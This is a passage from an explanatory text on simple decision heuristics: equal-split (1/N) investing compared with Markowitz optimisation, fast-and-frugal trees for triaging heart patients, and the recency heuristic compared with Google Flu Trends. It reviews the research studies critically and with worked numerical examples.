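Lee traces this to recognition itself. Students who knew very few cities knew the largest ones, and students who knew nearly all of them had missed only some of the smallest. For both groups, the recognised city was the larger one about 90% of the time. Students who knew about half of the cities could use recognition most often, but for them the figure was only between 60% and 70%, because many things besides population affected which cities they knew.

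A less-is-more effect would not show that people use the recognition heuristic, because Beaman, Smith and colleagues (2010) found in *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic* that other ways of deciding can also produce one. Lee's students mostly chose the name they knew and were usually right when they did, but those who had heard of more cities still scored slightly higher.

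## Splitting money equally among investments

Someone with savings to spread over several investments has to decide how much to put into each. The simplest answer is the 1/N rule, which is to put an equal share into each of the N investments. In about the fourth century, Rabbi Isaac bar Aha advised people to split their wealth equally, with a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Gigerenzer counts 1/N as a heuristic because the investor ignores all past returns. She weights all investments equally, as tallying does with cues.

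The main alternative is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952 and which won him a Nobel prize in 1990. The investor estimates each investment's average return, its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and its correlation with every other investment. She then chooses the shares that make

average return − (γ/2) × variance

as large as possible for the portfolio as a whole, where γ is larger the more she dislikes risk. Correlations matter because investments that rise and fall at different times partly cancel each other's swings. If she cares only about average return and variance and knows the true figures, she can't do better. In practice she has to estimate them, and with 25 investments that means 25 averages, 25 volatilities and 300 correlations.

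Markowitz himself took a simpler approach to his retirement savings, according to a story that Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* retells from one of Gigerenzer's books. He expected to feel stupid if the stock market soared without him or crashed while he was invested, so he "went 50-50".

### An ordinary accident with two funds

Suppose two funds each have a true average return of 8% a year above what a safe savings account pays, a volatility of 20%, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Nothing distinguishes them, so the right split is half and half. The investor doesn't know this. She has ten years of returns, in which the first fund happened to earn 10% a year and the second 6%. Even if she has the volatilities and the correlation exactly right, she is in trouble. For two equally volatile funds, Markowitz's formula makes each holding proportional to the fund's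 own average minus the correlation times the other fund's average:

- First fund: 10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6
- Second fund: 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3.0

These add up to 1.6, so the shares are 4.6 / 1.6 = 288% and −3.0 / 1.6 = −188%. A negative share means selling short, which is borrowing units of a fund and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. With $10,000, she sells short $18,750 of the second fund and puts $28,750 into the first.

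The formula gives such extreme weights because the funds move almost together. Holding one and selling the other short cancels most of the risk, so a gap of four percentage points looks like a profit with almost no risk. If the correlation were zero, the same estimates would give a split of 62.5% to 37.5%.

The yearly difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 20% × √(2 × 0.1) = 8.9%, and its ten-year average has a standard deviation of 8.9% / √10 = 2.8%. Chance alone therefore produces a gap of four percentage points or more, in either direction, in about one decade in six.

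She expects to earn 17.5% a year from this portfolio. She will actually earn 8% on average, as with any other split, but with a volatility of 28.8% instead of 19.5%. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, identified this as the method's major problem: it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and can do worse than equal weighting. He still preferred it to many improvised methods. Much of the later work consists of attempts to tame it, and the example shows how the main ones operate:

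| What the investor does with the same ten years of data | First fund | Second fund | True volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula as it stands | 288% | −188% | 28.8% |
| Pulls both averages halfway towards 8%, then uses the formula | 169% | −69% | 22.2% |
| Uses the formula but forbids short selling | 100% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Ignores average returns and minimises the variance | 50% | 50% | 19.5% |
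| Uses 1/N | 50% | 50% | 19.5% |

A crude ban on short selling removes nearly all the damage. But I chose an example in which the equal split is correct. If the averages of 10% and 6% had been the true ones, the extreme portfolio would have earned 0.61 points of return for each point of volatility, and the equal split only 0.41.

Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014), in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics*, describe 1/N as completely biased but free of error from variance. They are right about variance, since the rule gives the same answer whatever the sample. But its bias depends on how far the best split is from an equal one, and in the example it is zero. They suggest that 1/N suits cases where N is large, the sample is small and the future is hard to predict.

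### The contest with fourteen models

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 1/N on real returns against 14 models, including the plain Markowitz method. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives the details. Some models pull the estimated average returns towards a common value or towards the predictions of a theory of share prices. Others minimise variance without using average returns, forbid short selling, or mix two portfolios. The seven sets of monthly returns included ten sectors of the American S&P 500 index, ten industries, the stock markets of eight countries, and American shares grouped by company size and by book value relative to price.

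For each month, they estimated the inputs each model needed from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month. They then moved forward a month and repeated the process, so they judged every model out of sample.

They used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the share of her wealth she has to trade each month. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the data sets. The ratios in the first column assume an investor who knew all the returns in advance, so nobody could have achieved them.

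| Data set | Best portfolio in hindsight | Markowitz method, out of sample | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten S&P 500 sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Shares grouped by size and value, with four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The Markowitz method had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N in every data set, and its portfolios were often absurd. In the industry data, the share of a single holding ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000 percent because the formula divides by a sum (1.6 in the two-fund example) that is sometimes close to zero.

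The Bayesian models did only slightly better. The best ones ignored average returns and limited short selling, but no model consistently beat 1/N on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. DeMiguel and his colleagues wrote that they did not mean to advocate 1/N, only to use it as a benchmark for other methods.

### Where the 3,000 months come from

The study's best-known result is its estimate of how much data the Markowitz method would need before it could be expected to beat 1/N. It would need around 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gigerenzer cites the 500-year figure in his book *Risk Savvy*.

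The calculation is short if one assumes that the investor knows the volatilities and correlations and has to estimate only the average returns. The Markowitz method then wins once the number of months exceeds

N / (S² − E²)

where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues took S = 0.15 and E = 0.12 to represent the American stock market. With 25 assets this gives 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. Other plausible values give very different answers:

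| Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio | Sharpe ratio of 1/N | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 3,090 | 6,170 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 830 | 1,670 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 210 | 420 |

If she also has to estimate the volatilities and correlations, she needs more months of data. In the last row, the requirement for 50 assets rises to about 600 months. The figures also depend on small differences. Elsewhere in the draft, DeMiguel and colleagues used the values 0.1477 and 0.1447 from simulated data for 25 assets and got 29,227 months, more than 2,400 years.

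The 250-year figure assumes that even the best portfolio is only slightly better than an equal split. If that is true, an investor who splits equally gives up little, and she would naturally need a very long record to find the improvement. The formula also assumes that returns are normally distributed, with the same averages and correlations for centuries, and that the investor uses the plain method without any of the remedies. It overstates how well an equal split does, because it assumes that she divides her money perfectly between the 1/N portfolio and cash, which she could do only if she knew how well 1/N will perform. Collins used to repeat the 500-year figure but decided to stop after reading the replies.

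### Better estimates

In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington published the best-known reply, arguing that the problem was the inputs, not the optimiser. Over the 60 months to February 2009, which included the financial crisis, the S&P 500 returned −5.66% and bonds about 3%. An investor who used these figures as her forecast would be assuming that shares are riskier than bonds and also earn less, in which case nobody would hold shares. Markowitz never intended past returns to be used so mechanically.

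*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) reports tests of optimised portfolios with simpler inputs. The researchers ignored average returns, used one fixed estimate for each asset from a long period before the test, or let the record grow instead of dropping old months. These portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones out of sample. The researchers also argue that anyone who prefers 1/N is implying that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. That goes too far, because the case for 1/N requires only that five or ten years of returns are too few to estimate so many numbers. They partly concede this in their choice of inputs. A sensible long-run estimate is a prior, and the portfolios that did well combined it with data, much as the intermediate priors did in the contest between regression and tallying.

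The two camps disagree about whether a longer record helps. DeMiguel and his colleagues had also tried a growing record and saw only a slight improvement. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023 and deducted trading costs of 0.5% of every amount traded. On the S&P sectors, the plain Markowitz method traded 288% of the investor's wealth in an average month, which cost 1.4% of that wealth, compared with about 2% traded and a cost of 0.01% under 1/N.

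Testing twelve of the original rules against 1/N on six data sets gives 72 comparisons. The table counts those in which the rule's Sharpe ratio was statistically significantly higher than that of 1/N (at the 10% level).

| Returns used for the estimates | Significant wins over 1/N, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Last 5 years | 8 |
| Last 10 years | 19 |
| All earlier returns, at least 10 years | 24 |

If no rule were truly better or worse than 1/N, luck would produce about seven wins, so five years of data are almost useless, though a longer record helps. Gelmini and Uberti count only five wins in the original study, and they attribute the increase to the higher volatility of recent markets. This fits a simulation in the 2006 draft, where the Markowitz method with ten assets beat 1/N after 360 months when each share had a lot of risk of its own, but not when it had a normal amount. Still, no rule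 won in every data set, and an investor would have had to know in advance which one to choose.

Twelve of the 19 wins with ten years of data came from the two data sets built from shares sorted by size and value, which many researchers use. Valeriy Zakamulin argued in 2017 that optimisers do well on these sets because shares with low volatility have tended to earn more than theory predicts, and an optimiser that avoids risk buys them automatically. Li worries that reported wins over 1/N depend on a few preselected data sets, and designed a test that pools the results of 13 supposedly superior rules across many data sets. Po-Hsuan Hsu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that most of the published advantage disappears after a correction for data snooping, which means trying many methods and reporting only the ones that worked.

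Some of the more successful methods estimate fewer quantities. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek blamed the 2009 result largely on a research design that put the Markowitz method at a disadvantage. In 2012 they proposed two rules that beat 1/N even after trading costs. One divides the money based only on volatility, with less in the more volatile assets. It ignores the correlations between assets, as take-the-best ignores the dependencies between cues.

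In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) still optimise, but over fewer assets. An investor who knew the true figures could never lose by considering more assets, because she could always hold none of the new ones. When she has to estimate the figures, each extra asset brings more estimation error as well as more opportunity. They calculate that, for shares with typical, rather high correlations, the best number of assets is slightly below half the number of months in the record, so just under 60 for a ten-year record. On seven data sets of around 100 assets each, optimising over this smaller number beat optimising over all of them in almost 90% of the configurations they tried. After trading costs, it also consistently beat 1/N for some of their ten ways of selecting the assets, but an investor would have to choose one of the ten beforehand.

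An investor may also know something that isn't in past returns. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, report that someone with modest forecasting ability gains a lot from the mean-variance approach, even with trading costs, and gains more as she considers more assets. This is convincing for investors who have that ability, but Collins doubts that ordinary investors do.

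*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) offers a reason why an equal split, which uses no data, is so hard to beat. Equal shares give the lowest possible portfolio variance exactly when the sum of an asset's variance and its covariances with all the others is the same for every asset. The covariance of two assets is their correlation multiplied by both their volatilities. Many real data sets seem to come close to this condition.

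An equal split usually comes close enough to the lowest possible risk, because a portfolio's risk changes much less than the proportions invested in each asset. For two funds with a correlation of 0.9 and volatilities of 20% and 25%, the portfolio with the lowest variance holds 140% in the less volatile fund and −40% in the other. Its volatility is 19.5%, compared with 21.9% for an equal split, and trading costs and estimation errors could easily erase that advantage.

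### Who wrote the list?

An investor can use 1/N without knowing past returns, but she needs a list of options, and her allocation depends heavily on what is on it. Collins asks what N is for an investor with two bonds and three stocks. If N is five, she puts 60% of her money into stocks. If she counts "stocks" and "bonds" as the two options, she puts in 50%. Under the same rule, an employee whose pension plan offers four stock funds and one bond fund puts 80% into stocks, while an employee whose plan offers one stock fund and four bond funds puts in 20%. The two employees take very different risks, though neither has decided how much risk to take.

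Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang found in 2006 that members of retirement plans tend to pick a few of the funds on offer and divide their contributions about evenly among them.

A longer list isn't necessarily much safer. If all N assets have a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the volatility of an equal split is

20% × √(0.5 + 0.5/N)

which is 17.3% with two assets, 14.8% with ten and 14.3% with fifty. It can never fall below 14.1%, however many similar assets she adds. After the first ten or so, she gains more by adding a different kind of asset than by adding another of the same kind.

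When the head of investment at a financial firm asked Gigerenzer whether customers could invest on their own if 1/N was all they needed, he said many questions were still open, including how large N should be, what kind of stocks to include and when to rebalance.

In the contests, professionals had already made most of the choices about what to hold. An investor who divides her money equally among ten sectors of the S&P 500 holds several hundred large American companies selected by an index committee, and no single bankruptcy can hurt her much. She makes no estimates, but she benefits from a great deal of other people's information. Someone who splits her savings equally among ten shares that friends have recommended is using the same rule, but she can infer very little from these results about how she will do.

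## Sorting heart patients with three questions

The rules so far compare options or divide money among them. Other decisions require classification, which means putting a single case into one of two groups. When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor can send him to the coronary care unit, where staff can treat a heart attack at once, or to a nursing bed with a heart monitor. A patient with a heart attack may die if she sends him to the nursing bed, but if she sends everyone to the unit, its few beds fill up with people who don't need them.

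Over 21 months in the mid-1980s, trainee doctors at a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan sent 97 of 108 patients with a suspected heart problem (90%) to the coronary care unit, although only 24 of the 108 had a heart attack (Green and Mehr, 1997, *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*). *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) calls this defensive decision-making, because patients may sue a doctor for doing too little but not for doing too much. The hospital also encouraged doctors to use the unit for anyone with chest pain.

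### A chart that changed decisions without being used

Researchers had already developed the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument for this decision. It is a logistic regression formula that uses seven yes-or-no facts to calculate the probability that the patient's heart is short of blood. The facts are whether he reports chest pain, whether it is his main complaint, whether he has had a heart attack before, whether he takes nitroglycerin for chest pain, and whether his electrocardiogram (ECG) shows each of three abnormalities. A doctor can skip the arithmetic by using a pocket card that lists 54 probabilities, ranging from 4% to 90%.

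Corey and Merenstein (1987) found that it stayed accurate in a new setting, but that doctors there used it for only 2.8% of eligible patients.

Lee Green explained the chart to his department in November 1987. In July 1988 he began a year-long trial with 89 patients. The trainees had the cards in alternate weeks, and they put 17 of 30 patients (57%) in the unit in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. The cards had no visible effect, but the rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial, when nobody had a card. In the six months after the trial it was 64%, still far below 90%.

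The trainees could not recall the chart's probabilities when Green and Mehr interviewed them, but they remembered the seven facts. Green and Mehr concluded that the trainees had learned which facts to look at and had stopped paying attention to others that merely seemed informative, but could not rule out other causes. Colleagues had often commented at department meetings on needless admissions, and Hagen (1997) gave this informal feedback much of the credit in an editorial in the same issue, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*.

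### The three questions

Green and Mehr then looked for rules that a doctor could follow in her head and that would match the chart. One was a form of tallying: send the patient to the unit if he has more than two of the seven factors. The other became the best-known example of a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the classification at once:

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike of a heartbeat? If yes, send him to the unit.
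2. If not, is chest pain his main complaint? If no, send him to a nursing bed.
3. If it is, does he have any of the other factors (a past heart attack, nitroglycerin use, a flattened ST segment or abnormal T waves)? If yes, send him to the unit. If no, send him to a nursing bed.

As in take-the-best, one answer can settle the matter and the later facts can't overturn it. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, give enough counts for the 89 trial patients to show what happens at each exit:

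| Exit | Patients | Heart attacks | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST change | 33 | 13 | unit |
| No ST change, chest pain not the main complaint | 29 | 0 | nursing bed |
| No ST change, chest pain, another factor | 17 | 2 | unit |
| No ST change, chest pain, no other factor | 10 | 0 | nursing bed |

The tree sends all 15 heart attack patients to the unit, along with 35 of the 74 others (47%). It needs an average of 1.9 questions per patient. The doctors had put 13 of the 15 in the unit at admission (87%), with about as many false alarms as the tree. The ECG question alone would also have caught 13, with only 20 false alarms.

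The chart's hit and false-alarm rates depend on whether a hospital admits everyone above a 20% probability, only those above 60%, or uses some other cutoff, so there is no single pair to compare with these. Green and Mehr plotted the rates for a range of cutoffs and judged that both simple rules did as well as the chart and the trainees.

Later accounts are more enthusiastic. Wegwarth and colleagues write that the tree was more accurate than both the chart and the doctors' intuition. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, say that Green and Mehr introduced it at the hospital to replace the chart, and that doctors there still use it. But in 1997 Green and Mehr claimed only a tie, and they offered the rules as examples of how a doctor could decide, not as rules their trainees had been following. Fifteen heart attacks are too few to support a stronger claim, because a tree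 that misses 18% of heart attacks in the long run would still catch 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty.

### Four trees from the same questions

Every question in a fast-and-frugal tree has one exit, except the last, which has two. With three questions in a fixed order, the builder still has to decide whether "yes" or "no" ends the classification at the first question, and again at the second. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 trees. Their effects are easiest to see on an invented group of 100 patients, 20 of whom are having a heart attack:

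| ECG change | Chest pain | Other factor | Score | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The score gives 4 points for an ECG change, 2 for chest pain and 1 for another factor. These weights are noncompensatory, since 2 + 1 is less than 4. Each tree sorts patients exactly as a minimum score would:

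| Tree | Exit at the ECG question | Exit at the chest pain question | Score needed for the unit | Missed heart attacks | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | no: nursing bed | no: nursing bed | 7 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Strict | no: nursing bed | yes: unit | 5 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Lenient | yes: unit | no: nursing bed | 3 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Most lenient | yes: unit | yes: unit | 1 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

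Under the strict tree, a patient without an ECG change goes to a nursing bed at once. A patient with an ECG change and chest pain goes to the unit. For a patient with an ECG change but no chest pain, the third question determines where he goes. This tree admits only the patients in the first three rows of the invented group. Green and Mehr's tree has the same exits as the lenient tree and admits the patients in the first five rows.

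The strictest tree makes the fewest errors, but it misses 12 of the 20 heart attacks, so few patients would want their doctor to choose it. If a missed heart attack is k times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 12k + 2 for the strictest tree, 6k + 10 for the strict one, 3k + 24 for the lenient one and k + 50 for the most lenient. The strictest tree is best only if k is below about 1.3, the strict tree from there up to about 4.7, and the lenient tree from there up to 13. The most lenient tree is best for anyone who thinks a missed heart attack is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

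In 2011 Shenghua Luan, Lael Schooler and Gigerenzer studied such trees in general and found that the exits mainly determine how readily a tree classifies people as sick, while the questions determine how well it distinguishes the sick from the healthy.

### Choosing the exits

Martignon and colleagues describe two simple rules for building a tree. For each question, both use the share of patients answering "yes" who are ill and the share answering "no" who are well. Under the MaxVal rule, the builder ranks the questions by the larger of these two shares and puts each question's exit on that side. Under the Zig-Zag rule, she alternates between "yes" and "no" exits, each time picking the question that is most reliable for that kind of exit.

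MaxVal would have been dangerous in Michigan. Of the 33 patients with an ST change, 13 had a heart attack (39%), while 54 of the 56 without an ST change did not (96%). The share is larger for "no", so MaxVal sends patients without an ST change to a nursing bed. Most patients in the group were not having a heart attack, so a "no" to the other questions is also usually right, and MaxVal puts the exits there too. This produces the strictest tree, which would have caught at most 10 of the 15 heart attacks, since only 10 of those patients had both an ST change and chest pain.

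Zig-Zag avoids this by forcing an early exit to the unit. But neither method accounts for how bad each kind of error is, so a hospital that builds a tree this way still has to count its misses and false alarms and decide whether they are acceptable.

### Simple to use, expensive to build

Leo Breiman and colleagues published another famous three-question tree in 1984, which sorts people who have just had a heart attack by their risk of dying within 30 days. Patients whose systolic blood pressure falls to 91 or below in the first 24 hours are at high risk. Among the rest, those no older than 62.5 are at low risk, and older patients are at high risk only if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat.

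A doctor can ask these three questions in seconds, but finding them required an extensive computer search. The tree-building program CART used the records of 215 patients, with 19 measurements each. For every measurement, it tried each possible cutoff, up to 214 of them, and kept the question that best separated the patients who died from those who survived. It repeated the search within each resulting group until it had a large tree, then pruned it back. The 62.5-year age cutoff comes from this search. The Breiman tree shows that a good rule can use little information, but it gives no evidence that a person could learn such a rule from a few cases.

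The Michigan tree also relied on a lot of earlier research. Green and Mehr took its factors from the chart, whose developers had considered 57 variables before settling on seven and had tested the chart on several thousand patients in New England. In both examples, little was known about the new patient, but there was plenty of data on past patients.

A decision tree can take little effort to build if experienced people supply the questions. In *A Transparent, Simple AI Tool*, Martignon, Engel and Erickson describe one that came from interviews with 17 doctors and hospital assistants in Tübingen early in the Covid pandemic. The staff used three facts, including blood oxygen and blood pressure, to decide who needed a hospital bed. The tree was ready when they needed it, but the article gives no figures on how often it was right.

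### Trees against statistical methods

*FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) introduces a program that builds fast-and-frugal trees from data and tests it on ten real data sets. The trees predicted new cases about as well as regression and random forests, which combine the votes of many large trees.

Martignon and colleagues compared classification methods on eleven medical and veterinary data sets of 62 to 768 cases. Each method learned from 15%, 50% or 90% of the cases, as few as nine in the smallest set. Naive Bayes did best overall, and trees built by Zig-Zag and MaxVal were only slightly less accurate. Logistic regression and CART performed much the same. As in the contest on twenty data sets, the researchers split every numerical measurement at the median, which puts regression at a disadvantage.

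Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017), in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, tested a different rival method, which finds all past patients with exactly the same answers and predicts the most common outcome among them. No method does better on patients already on record. On new patients in eleven medical data sets, however, naive Bayes and the trees generally beat it. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, so a record of a few hundred patients contains no match for many new patients.

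These results suggest that a doctor who uses a tree usually gives up little accuracy compared with standard methods, and she can remember the tree and explain it to a patient. But overall accuracy is a poor guide, as the invented patients show, because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Hit rates alone are also a poor guide. Wegwarth and colleagues describe a two-question tree for children with pneumonia, in which a doctor prescribes macrolide antibiotics only if the child is older than three and has had a fever for more than two days. The tree identified 72% of the cases caused by the bacterium that calls for macrolides, compared with 75% for a scoring system based on logistic regression. We can't tell which method is better without also knowing how many false alarms each produced.

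### Rules in real clinics

A rule's accuracy on old records matters less than what happens when doctors use it. Hagen notes that when researchers tested a more complicated chest pain protocol in practice, admissions didn't change significantly. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports a better result for another rule, tested on about 1,000 patients. Among patients who turned out to have no major complications, doctors sent 21% to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward before they had the rule and 36% with it. With the rule, they put 33 of the 35 patients who did have complications in a coronary or monitored bed, compared with 8 of 9 before. The evidence on safety is limited because it rests on two misses with the rule and one before it.

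In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) had six examiners judge ultrasound images of 149 lumps in the parotid, a salivary gland near the ear, as benign or malignant. The researchers then fitted a decision tree to each examiner's answers to describe how that examiner decided. After pruning, only two facts remained in the trees: whether the patient had had a tumour before, and what the lump's boundary looked like. The examiners also differed in how readily they called a lump malignant, much as trees with different exits do.

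Such a tree can reproduce a doctor's answers without showing how she reached them. Pillong and colleagues did not test whether doctors decide better with a tree. They found four lumps that all six examiners got wrong.

### Other hospitals and unusual patients

Wegwarth and colleagues argue that a chart fitted to patients in New England might do worse in Seattle, and that a simpler rule would hold up better in new places because it is less prone to overfitting. This is plausible, but the direct evidence favours the chart, whose predictions still had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual risks when Corey and Merenstein tried it elsewhere. The tree's figures come from one small hospital in Michigan. An emergency or clinic doctor had already decided that each of the 89 patients there needed admission, so a high share of them, 17%, were having a heart attack. If the tree worked equally well where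 only 5% of patients were having one, it would send ten patients to the unit for every heart attack, compared with 3.3 in Michigan.

A bigger danger is that the tree stops too early for some patients. A man might have some chest pain that isn't his main complaint, a past heart attack, a flattened ST segment, and abnormal T waves, and take nitroglycerin. The chart gives a 67% probability that his heart is short of blood. A flattened ST segment doesn't count as a change at the first question, so the tree sends him to a nursing bed at the second. The chart gives only 17% for another man with a raised ST segment but no chest pain or history of heart trouble, and the tree sends him to the unit. In Michigan, none of the 29 patients whom the tree would have stopped at the second question had a heart attack, but that is too few patients to show that stopping there is safe.

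The back of the chart's card warned doctors that some patients, particularly those with diabetes, may have a heart short of blood and show almost none of the signs the chart records. If a diabetic comes in feeling weak and sick, with no chest pain and a normal ECG, the chart gives him a low probability and the tree sends him to a nursing bed. Adding a question to the tree that sent diabetics straight to the unit would catch him, but it would also admit every other diabetic with a suspected heart problem. The card told doctors to use the chart to supplement their own judgement, and doctors using the three questions need the same advice.

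## Forecasting flu from the latest figure

The Michigan tree relies on old patient records, which is reasonable as long as heart attacks show the same signs from year to year. Flu is less regular. A new strain can spread outside the usual season, and a forecaster with years of weekly figures may then find that only the last few are still useful.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the share of doctor visits each week that are for flu-like symptoms, but it publishes the figure a week or two late. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to avoid this delay by estimating the current week's share from people's Google searches.

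### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google's engineers checked 50 million search terms for those whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's flu figures from 2003 to 2007. They combined 45 of them in a linear formula. On data from 2007 and 2008, the formula's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. A correlation this high is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a constant error doesn't lower it. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

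The engineers had only 1,152 official figures to match against the 50 million terms, so many terms were bound to match for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high school basketball matched well, for example, presumably because people play it in winter. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but less obvious ones could remain, and a formula that partly detects winter works only when flu spreads in winter.

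In 2009 swine flu spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends underestimated it that summer. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes the new version Google released that September, which used about 160 search terms and was built with data from the start of the pandemic. From August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015.

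Google Flu Trends' overestimates are more likely to have come from changes to Google's search engine than from news reports that led healthy people to search for flu, which is the usual explanation. News reports may have contributed, but the 2009 version had coped with earlier media panics, and a panic doesn't last two years. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches to users, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu, but outsiders could not check this because Google never published the search terms it used.

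### The latest figure against Google

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with a rule they call the recency heuristic. A person who uses it predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the most recent week on record:

p(t) = o(t − 1)

where p(t) is the prediction for week t and o(t − 1) is the official figure for the week before. Statisticians call this the naive forecast. It has nothing to estimate, and the person looks up one number.

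The researchers covered every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The CDC's weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and it releases each report on the following Friday. Someone using the rule can therefore predict this week's share on Friday, when last week's figure comes out. Google updated its estimate daily and finalized it on Saturday. The comparison ignores Google's advantage of giving an estimate earlier in the week, when the newest official figure was a week older.

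Some doctors report late, so the CDC revises its first figure. The main comparison used the final figures, which nobody had on the Friday in question. Kandula and Shaman (2019) had pointed out this problem in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis with the CDC's first figures. The table shows average errors in percentage points, so a forecast of 2% when the true share is 5% has an error of 3.

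| Method | Average error, final figures | Average error, first-released figures |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on the latest figure, refitted every week | about the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Figure from the same week a year earlier | 0.73 | not tested |

The rule's error was about half of Google's on the final figures and about a third lower than Google's on the first-released ones. The rule also had a smaller error than Google in most weeks in each of the CDC's ten U.S. regions. But with the figures a forecaster would have had at the time, a regression with two adjustable weights did slightly better than the rule on average.

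The rule's average error equals the average change from one week to the next. The share of flu visits usually changes little in a week, so this error is small, at 0.20 points against an average share of a little under 2%. The rule that uses the figure from a year earlier also relies on a single number and estimates nothing, yet it did worst, so accuracy depends on which number is used.

### Why old data can hurt

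So far, the argument for ignoring information has been about variance, the scatter in what a method learns from small samples. A changing process gives another reason to ignore information. Observations from before the change are evidence about a process that no longer exists, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

In an invented series, the share of visits for flu stays near 2% for six weeks and then jumps to around 5%. One forecaster predicts that each week will match the latest value, and another predicts the average of all earlier weeks. Their forecasts start in week five, after four weeks with shares of 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8%.

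| Week | Actual share | Latest value | Its error | Average of all earlier weeks | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.02 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.00 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 2.44 | 2.46 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 2.75 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 3.02 | 1.78 |

Before the jump, the average is the better forecast because it cancels out random ups and downs. In week 7 both forecasters fail. After that, the one who uses the latest value recovers completely, while the one who uses the average is still 1.8 points too low three weeks later. Averaging over a longer record would have made her recovery even slower.

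Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, gives the general form of this argument. Suppose the share varies independently from week to week around a fixed level, with standard deviation σ. Someone who knows the level and predicts it has a mean squared error of σ². Someone who predicts the latest value has an error of 2σ², because her forecast includes last week's random deviation and she still can't foresee this week's. If the level then jumps by d and nobody notices, the first person's error rises to d² + σ² and stays there until she updates her model. The second person's error is larger for one week and then returns to 2σ². From then until the first person updates, the second person's error is lower if d is larger than σ.

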